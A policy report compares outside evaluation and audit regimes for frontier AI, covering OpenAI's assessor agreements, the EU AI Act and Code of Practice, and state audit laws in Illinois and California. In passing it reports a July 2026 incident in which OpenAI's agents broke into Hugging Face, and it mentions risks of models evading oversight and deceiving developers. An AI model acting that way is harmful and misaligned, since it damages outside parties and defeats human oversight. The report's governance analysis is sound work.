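In September Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and critics compared the November agreements with that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams.

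OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a process for getting statements from the company about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are assessing.

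The lack of agreed standards explains some caution, but OpenAI had examples to follow. METR had published its proposals in October, and Anthropic had by then given METR much broader access. A better defence of OpenAI's approach is that six people with four defined claims and the relevant data may reach firmer conclusions in four months than six people who can look almost anywhere. But because the scope is narrow, their reports will be less useful for finding a danger that neither they nor OpenAI thought to include.

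Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators, especially as no one forced OpenAI to invite them, but says the agreements do not meet Altman's September pledge. He also notes that OpenAI cited the White House Accord without mentioning that pledge. The Accord, which the president signed, calls for less than Altman had already promised on his own. It calls for an independent assessment of a company's controls and does not mention employee-like access, so the November agreements may well satisfy it.

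OpenAI's commitment had come into question before the agreements appeared. In October it dismissed three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's words an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted "to quietly walk back". OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase.

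The published terms support the former employees' view that access, for now, falls short of what Altman promised. They don't show whether the dismissals were related to evaluators. The former employees may judge OpenAI harshly because they lost their jobs, but Korbak had seen an outside investigation from the company's side and knew what access it needed. Whatever the reason for his departure, OpenAI lost someone who could explain its systems to outsiders.

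### The three arrangements compared

| | Hugging Face investigation, July–August 2026 | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Six days on site; about 1,300 transcripts and the message board; no direct search of OpenAI's systems | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Different for each assessor; Apollo gets the models, data and code relevant to four agreed claims |
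| **Staff contact** | Conversations with nine researchers, at the investigators' request | Employees may share information as with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Apollo may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others |
| **Publication** | OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories, which METR can criticise publicly | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, and Apollo needs attestation or independent proof for what staff tell it |
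| **Payment** | No fee; free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 | METR's standard policy rules out a fee; Anthropic says evaluators must not depend on it financially | METR's standard policy rules out a fee; unclear for the other three |

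## The European Union: external evaluation backed by legal powers

European law provides for external evaluation of frontier models in two ways. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models before release. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses it access, a power that neither Britain's AISI nor America's CAISI has.

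### A duty to evaluate, but not to invite outsiders

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the European market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

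Article 55 requires the provider of such a model (the company that puts it on the market) to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, as the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026) explains.

Article 55 does not specify who must run the tests. One of the Act's recitals, which guide how courts read it, mentions "internal or independent external testing" where appropriate, so a company could argue that its own staff are enough. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, clearly requires outside testers. Independent experts drafted the chapter over nine months, with feedback from companies and civil society.

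The Code is a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Companies that follow the Code can use it to show that they meet Article 55. Others must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

According to The Decoder, the first draft gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, as an example of who might test a model before deployment. The final text leaves the AI Office out of this stage. The company chooses the evaluators, and the AI Office receives a report.

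### Which companies signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI are on the Commission's list of the Code's signatories, according to Arab48. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on outside evaluators, and called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

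Kaplan's objection has some merit on external evaluators, which the Code asks for but Article 55 does not mention. But Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and the Commission could reasonably treat outside testing as part of that. Meta is still bound by the Act despite refusing to sign the Code, and it arguably faces more legal uncertainty than the signatories because it cannot point to an agreed way of complying.

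### When a signatory must bring in evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a company to have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. Every company that signs must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

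A company can do without outside evaluators in two situations.

The first is that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have been on the market before July 2025 or have passed the Code's full risk assessment, and the company must know it well. The new model must score no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general capability and of the particular risk, though the company may disregard minor gains that do not materially add to the risk. The company must also see no new way for the model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would make it materially more dangerous.

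The other is that the company looked for qualified evaluators but could not appoint any. The search had to start early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

To qualify, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect any confidential information they receive. Under the Code, evaluators are independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and the company does not control their conclusions. The White House Accord does not define independence.

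The Code's definition does not clearly rule out paid evaluators. An evaluator with many clients could take money from one of them without depending on it, but the Code does not limit the share of income that may come from one company. The Code also does not exclude state bodies, so AISI could probably serve as an external evaluator under it.

The company must give evaluators:

- adequate access to the model, which may include its internals, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards
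- relevant information, such as training data and earlier test results
- enough time, for which the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example that suits most risks and methods
- enough computing power and engineering support

AISI and Apollo Research had far less than 20 business days to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released the model in September 2025, after signing the Code but almost a year before the Commission could enforce the rules. The Code gives 20 business days as an example, not a minimum, so a shorter test would not automatically break the Code, but the company would need a good reason for it.

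### An example: releasing the most capable model on the market

Suppose a company has signed the Code, has trained a model more capable than any on the market, and wants to launch it in three months.

The provider cannot claim that the model is similarly safe for any of the four risks, because the model scores well above every possible reference model on general capability. Even if the new model were no better at biology than its predecessor, its higher general scores would rule out the exception for biological weapons.

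The company therefore has to find evaluators. If it appoints qualified teams to test for cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, but no suitable evaluator for biological weapons answers its call, it can still launch without an outside test of that risk. It must allow for the greater uncertainty, perhaps by adding stronger safeguards, and explain to the AI Office how it met the conditions for going ahead. If the call stays open for 20 business days and the tests take another 20, the process lasts about eight weeks, not counting contract negotiations.

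During the tests, the company may not store or analyse the evaluators' queries or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. AISI asks for much the same guarantee.

Suppose the cyber team finds that the model can break into well-defended networks. The team cannot block the launch. The company compares the finding with its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it wrote in advance and must justify to the AI Office. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before going ahead, for example by adding safeguards or restricting who can use the model. It must then assess the model again.

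By launch day the company must send the AI Office a Model Report, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. The report covers why the company chose its evaluators, what access and resources they had, and whether and how their findings influenced the decision to launch. The company attaches the evaluators' own reports as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

A company does not need the AI Office's approval to launch a model. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it may accept the full report up to 15 business days late, provided the company first sends an interim version with its reasons for launching. The AI Office might therefore read the evaluators' findings three weeks after customers get the model.

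The public sees less of the Model Report, because the company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive information.

After launch, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version of the model and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days. These terms are better than some that evaluators have accepted elsewhere, such as those SecureBio accepted at Anthropic.

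If the company later sells a smaller, cheaper model, it may be able to use the first model as its reference and skip outside testing.

### Outside checks on the company itself

The evaluators in this example test a model, but the Code also covers how a company manages risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses four responsibilities that a provider must assign, including risk assurance. Under the Code, someone must assure the board, or another suitable independent body, that the company's risk management is adequate. This assurance must be internal and, "as appropriate", external.

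The arrangement resembles the outside auditor and board committee of the White House Accord, but it also covers whether the controls are adequate. However, the European wording "as appropriate" allows a signatory to decide that it does not need an outside auditor, while the Accord calls for one.

### The Commission's own powers

The Act gives the Commission legal powers, so it does not have to rely on evaluators that a company has chosen. It can use these powers in sequence or skip steps.

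| Article | What it allows |
|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel, a body of independent experts, can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level |
| 91 | The Commission can request documents and other information from a provider |
| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do this on its behalf |
| 93 | The Commission can request measures to reduce a serious systemic risk, or ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
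| 101 | The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

According to Article 92 on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission can evaluate a model only to check compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the panel. It can ask for access through an API (an interface for sending queries to the model) or other technical means, including source code.

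The Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act, ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to carry out a requested measure. The €15 million ceiling applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the details of an evaluation. The Commission can demand far more access than AISI asks for. This may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state during a test. It may also include "all levels of access granted to employees", which is close to what Sam Altman promised outside evaluators at OpenAI. The Commission can make the company switch off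 logging that would reveal how the model is being tested.

When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it has to consider whether the expert shares ownership, staff or resources with a provider, and any contracts the expert has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. These links do not automatically disqualify an expert. The Commission would need to weigh METR's and Apollo's agreements with developers before appointing either. If it were very strict, it would exclude some of the most experienced evaluators in a small field.

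The Commission can choose experts through a public call or a tender, from a standing list, or directly from the scientific panel. A company can object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether to end the appointment.

The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and early evidence that a company has broken the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

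The Commission might struggle to use this power in time, because it may receive the Model Report only on launch day or later. It would then have to learn of the danger from another source, such as a whistleblower, an incident report or the scientific panel. A company might also challenge such an order in court, since Article 93 links the reduction of systemic risks to the results of an evaluation.

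Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. A case could therefore take months even if the facts were clear.

### What the Commission has done so far

Until August 2026 the Commission depended on developers' goodwill, as AISI does. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that Anthropic had not offered access to Mythos after four or five meetings about it. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access.

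The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. This date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on 26 August. The later date is probably when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed them publicly.

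Virkkunen told Euractiv that developers of some of the "most advanced" models had received questions about how they protect models from theft. From the start, the Commission also asked how much access developers give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release.

A second set of questions, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Some reports, including The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), give 30 as the total for all the requests, so probably far fewer developers had to answer questions about evaluators. The Commission has not named them. Virkkunen said some providers got no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Skipping the request saves work for both sides, but outsiders cannot tell which frontier developers had to give a formal answer.

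The letters were titled "Simple request for information". If a company does not reply, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores the second, Euractiv reports. In October the Commission was still reviewing the answers, according to Arab48. It does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92, formal proceedings or a fine by early December, though it may have begun an evaluation without announcing it.

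So the body with the strongest legal powers has published less about what frontier models can do than AISI has. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and companies that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply with the Act.

Staffing may slow the Commission down. The AI Office had more than 140 staff in spring 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in that unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. They advised the Commission to copy AISI, which had hired specialists from leading developers by approaching them directly, paying well and deciding quickly.

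The Commission can buy some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 it issued a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with assessing systemic risks. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, Mätzler reports. The scientific panel has 60 experts but did not meet in person until 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

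The AI Office also appears to be preparing for evaluations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the office held on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be. The office also asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations in the Commission's *Call for participants*.

### Cost, delay and trade secrets

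Companies have reason to worry about the cost of outside testing, though it is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. They have to supply computing power, engineers and staff time for each risk. The six-day investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of model access, and the Code envisages longer tests.

Cost would be a much bigger problem if the rules applied to companies well behind the frontier. The chapter's lead drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier for a company to show that its model should not be covered. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for support with external evaluations.

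Delay is a stronger objection, because eight weeks is a long time when competitors release new models every few months. A company can save about half of that time by keeping agreements with evaluators in place instead of searching for them before every launch. It can also run its own tests while the evaluators run theirs.

However, evaluators who begin a month before launch will often be testing an earlier checkpoint, so the company would need to repeat at least some tests on the final version. The Code provides for lighter tests throughout a model's development, but does not require outsiders to run them.

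Protecting trade secrets matters most when evaluators look inside a model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that evaluators need to go beyond reading outputs to find hidden risks, and considers how to do so securely. The Code requires evaluators to protect confidential information, and not every test includes access to weights. The Commission's experts must also keep business secrets and maintain security procedures, and the Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to do so. These safeguards do not rule out theft, and stolen weights cannot be recovered, so the Commission has good reason to demand access to weights only when a less intrusive test would not answer its question.

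### Whether the exceptions are too wide

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the AI safety organisation FAR.AI's website, calls the "similarly safe" exception "pretty broad ranging". It gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of a model together. If the company can show that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little left to do for them. This is sensible because evaluators are scarce and learn most from the strongest model.

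The exception could apply more widely than that. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider tested it. This matters less each year, because a new model that is no more capable than one from early 2025 is far behind the frontier. A greater concern is that the Code does not clearly stop a company from improving its models in small steps and using each one as the reference for the next, and these small gains could add up to a dangerous one. The company must justify each use of the exception in its Model Report, so the AI Office could notice the pattern if it has the staff to compare the reports.

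A company can partly control whether it qualifies for the exception for a failed search, because it could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept and then report that nobody suitable was available. There may also be a real shortage of evaluators. If ten companies each released two of these models a year, evaluators would have to cover 80 combinations of model and risk. The AI Office can question a company's explanation or run its own evaluation, but it would be testing a model already in use.

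### Models that never reach the market

The Act itself may contain a more serious gap than the Code's exceptions. Zhang Ying (2026), a legal commentator on the Chinese site Huxiu, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The duty to evaluate might therefore not cover a prototype that a company never intends to sell. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was such a prototype.

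The Code partly closes the gap. Its signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. But they are required to bring in external evaluators only for a full assessment, which they must complete before a launch or when they update a Model Report. A model that never launches may therefore not require a full assessment.

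OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, according to a Euractiv headline. The notification does not establish whether the Act covered the prototype, because other models also took part in the attack.

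## American state laws that require audits

Illinois will require the largest developers of frontier models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins calls this the first such requirement in the United States. California and New York require less of large developers, who must publish how they manage severe risks, including what role outside parties play. California has also passed two laws about the people who audit AI systems, but neither requires developers to hire them.

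### Disclosure in California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that would have required annual independent audits. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how risky their use was.

SB 53 has no audit requirement. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a written account of how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess those risks and its safeguards. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which third-party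 evaluators were involved.

A developer can meet this duty by reporting that no outsider was involved, much as it could under the "how, if at all" wording of the companies' Seoul pledges. But California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer makes a false statement about its framework or fails to follow it. If the framework says that outsiders will test every major model before release, that voluntary promise becomes enforceable. The developer's lawyers may therefore prefer vaguer wording, such as a promise to consult outsiders "where appropriate".

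New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An early draft required an annual independent audit, but legislators dropped that requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. The version they passed still barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to further amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's law.

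The final New York law does not require an audit either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three states' laws, describes the audit as Illinois's addition to a common template. New York therefore gave up both an outside audit and a rule that could have stopped a dangerous release.

### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 lets the state recognise some auditors as "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes.

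| | Registration under AB 1405 | Recognition under SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who needs it** | From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts an audit of the controls an AI developer needs to comply with California law | Nobody, but an auditor can apply for it as a mark of expertise in assessing AI risks |
| **What the auditor submits** | Contact details, certifications, the laws it audits under and a description of its procedures | Evidence of competence, and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use |
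| **What the agency does** | Lists auditors, takes reports of misconduct, and can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond | Publishes criteria by 1 January 2028, recognises auditors that meet them, and can suspend or end that recognition |
| **Payment by the audited company** | Allowed if the fee is reasonable | Allowed at market rates, but not if the fee depends on the result |
| **What the auditor reports** | Its findings, to the company | Its methods and changes in its funding, to the agency and legislature each year |

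Auditors register by filing their details, and registration does not show that the state has tested their competence. The law does impose duties on every registered auditor. An auditor cannot assess a system or process that it materially designed or operated for the company. For example, if Goodfire helped OpenAI build a monitoring system, it could not later audit that system. An auditor also cannot assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for what is being audited.

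The rules are weaker for auditors who move to the company they audited. An earlier draft barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could join the company the day after finishing. An auditor who hopes to do so has a reason to avoid a harsh conclusion. The final law also exempts accountants and accounting firms licensed in California from its independence rules if they follow their profession's standards.

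AB 1405 requires auditors to report what they could not assess and any material gaps in the access they received. This would make it difficult for a company to show its auditor a few selected documents and present the result as a full assessment. But the report goes to the company, and neither California law requires the company to publish it or send it to the state.

The register also covers only some outside evaluators. A team that checked whether a developer had followed its SB 53 framework would probably need to register, because California law requires the developer to follow that framework. Measuring only how well a model can hack probably would not require registration.

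CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill let private organisations certify models as safe. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption, and under the enacted law an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. A court can therefore consider how good the audit was, but developers have much less reason to commission one.

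A later version would have created a state commission to write audit standards. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, the commission would have set minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety beyond that. Legislators dropped the commission as well, and the agency will instead write criteria for the auditors based on existing standards. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework".

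### What Illinois requires

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, made audits a legal requirement.

**Who must have an audit.** The duty covers developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later training such as reinforcement learning. The computing threshold is ten times the European one. A start-up could therefore use investors' money to train one of the most capable models and owe no audit until its revenue passed the threshold. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

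**What the auditor checks.** The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the law that deals with frameworks and transparency. The developer must:

- publish a framework that covers ten topics, and follow it
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model
- send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule
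- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework

The ten topics include how the developer sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased weights and uses outside assessors. They also include the risks of using models internally, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. An auditor could therefore examine how a company handles a prototype it never plans to sell, which European law may not cover.

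This law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The reported damage from the attack on Hugging Face was far below these thresholds. A developer could reasonably treat such an attack as a warning of something worse, but the law does not clearly require the developer's framework to cover smaller incidents.

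Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The law does not mention interests held through a parent company, although it defines affiliates for other purposes. It also does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer, or how many years in a row a developer can use the same auditor. Illinois will not license or register auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor is competent.

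**Auditor access.** The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. It can require auditors to read documents on its premises, and can restrict copying and even note-taking. Auditors have no explicit right to test a model or interview staff. They could argue that they need access to the model to check the developer's claims, but the law refers to materials and does not specify whether these include model access.

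In the report, the auditor must describe and explain any material departure from the requirements and recommend improvements where appropriate. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The report lists the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they saw, and the lead auditor signs it.

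Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must send the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

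The state therefore has no automatic right to the full audit. The law exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation. The auditor knows what was redacted but may be unable to object publicly, because the developer can require confidentiality. METR, by contrast, can publicly criticise Anthropic's redactions.

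The attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that skips the audit, fails to publish it, makes false statements or breaks its own framework. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the law, and the state cannot use it to stop a release, even if an audit finds serious problems.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $3 million in little more than an hour. The European Commission could fine the same company hundreds of millions. An Illinois developer may worry more about the auditor's criticism being published than about the fine, especially if customers, investors or lawyers in another case can use it.

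Illinois legislators postponed the start of the audit requirement from 2027 to 2028, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5. They also clarified the auditor's qualifications and the protection of company secrets after concerns from Senate Republicans, the state emergency agency, Anthropic and the group Secure AI. The delay gives auditors time to prepare, but the law sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see one until late 2028 or later.

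### Auditing a company against its own rules

An auditor in Illinois will mostly check a developer against a framework that the developer wrote, whereas financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules set by someone else. The Illinois audit will therefore be only as demanding as the developer's framework.

Suppose one developer promises to run a particular biology test before every release, ask two outside teams to repeat it, and withhold any model that scores above 60 per cent until its safeguards pass a further test. An auditor can check each step. A second developer promises to "assess biological risks using appropriate methods and apply proportionate safeguards". It could release a more dangerous model after less testing and still get a clean audit, because almost anything it did might count as appropriate. The first developer could face a fine for missing one step, even if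 its model was safer.

The audit may therefore discourage precise promises. Illinois limits this by requiring frameworks to cover the ten topics and to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. As those standards become more precise, vague frameworks will be harder to defend. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. But it can loosen a rule without anyone's permission, even shortly before a release that would have broken that rule.

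Auditors have limited room to criticize a weak framework. Because they must assess internal controls, they have a reason to report that a safety team has no power to delay a launch, even if the framework never promised that power. They could also report that a promise was too vague to check. These comments might embarrass a developer, but a weak framework does not in itself break the law.

Such an audit could still be useful, because an auditor who can see internal records can often find out whether a developer did what it said it would. The White House Accord has the same limitation, but Illinois requires developers to publish the framework and a version of the audit.

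### Whether the duty came too early

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that audit requirements for frontier AI depend on methods that do not yet exist. California's Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument about AB 1405, telling legislators that the bill was "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. The Chamber warned that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and create distrust.

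The state laws give this objection some support. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the established ones concern company accounts and ordinary business controls, not the safety of frontier models. California requires registered auditors to use recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Illinois developers must start hiring auditors on the day California's criteria for recognised auditors are due, and a year before California's register becomes compulsory. The first Illinois audits may therefore rely heavily on methods each auditor devised alone.

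A bad audit can do more harm than none if customers and officials trust it. An auditor who finds that a developer ran every test in its framework may give the impression that the model is safe, even if the tests could not detect the danger. The developer can then cite the clean report when someone asks for stronger rules.

Supporters of audits reply that few people will develop and test methods until someone has to pay for audits. A legal duty gives firms a reason to hire specialists, and published reports let them compare their work. At the same hearing, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses rely on. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and that the two California laws were a first step toward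 building the infrastructure for later audit requirements.

The history of financial auditing supports both sides. The United States began to require independent audits of companies that sold shares to the public in the 1930s, before the profession had detailed auditing standards. In 1938 it emerged that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented much of its inventory, and that its auditors had not checked whether it existed. The profession then wrote its first formal standards, which required auditors to inspect inventory. The duty to audit helped produce better methods, but only after investors had relied on bad audits. A similar failure in AI could cause much worse harm than financial loss.

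The seriousness of the objection depends on what an auditor has to conclude. Auditors already know how to check whether a company published a document, ran a promised test or got the approvals its rules required, but nobody has a reliable way to show that a very capable model will not deceive its developer. The Illinois law mainly requires auditors to check compliance, so it can work with present methods, provided readers do not assume that a compliant company's models are safe.

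### The FRONTIER Act and federal pre-emption

Congress could replace these state rules with a national one. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in the House in July 2026, includes independent evaluation of frontier models. MLex describes the July legislation as bipartisan and names Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among its sponsors. The bill has not become law, so it does not yet require developers to admit evaluators or override any state law.

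Its effect on Illinois would depend on the final wording. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all (express pre-emption). Illinois could keep a stricter audit if Congress made independent evaluation a national minimum, but the Illinois audit would end if Congress barred states from regulating frontier developers, even if the federal replacement were weaker.

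Illinois has prepared for a federal law that does not override its own. The state can let developers comply with federal requirements instead of its own, but only if the federal ones include independent audits and incident reporting that are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal rules would also break Illinois law. The White House Accord probably would not qualify because it has no comparable duty to report incidents.

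There are good arguments for a single national rule, since a developer sells the same model in every state and fifty different audits would waste scarce experts' time. So far, though, only Illinois requires audits, and its law otherwise closely follows those of California and New York. The main practical danger of federal pre-emption is that Congress might remove Illinois's requirement before anyone has learned from it.

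Federal politicians have tried to restrict state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the challenges will succeed only if a judge agrees that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

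### California's suit against OpenAI

State audit requirements did not apply in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California is instead trying to hold the company responsible afterwards, under general laws that do not mention AI. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of developing dangerous models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

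According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading people about how safely it tested its models. The state also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a community or a considerable number of people, and that this danger outweighs its social value.

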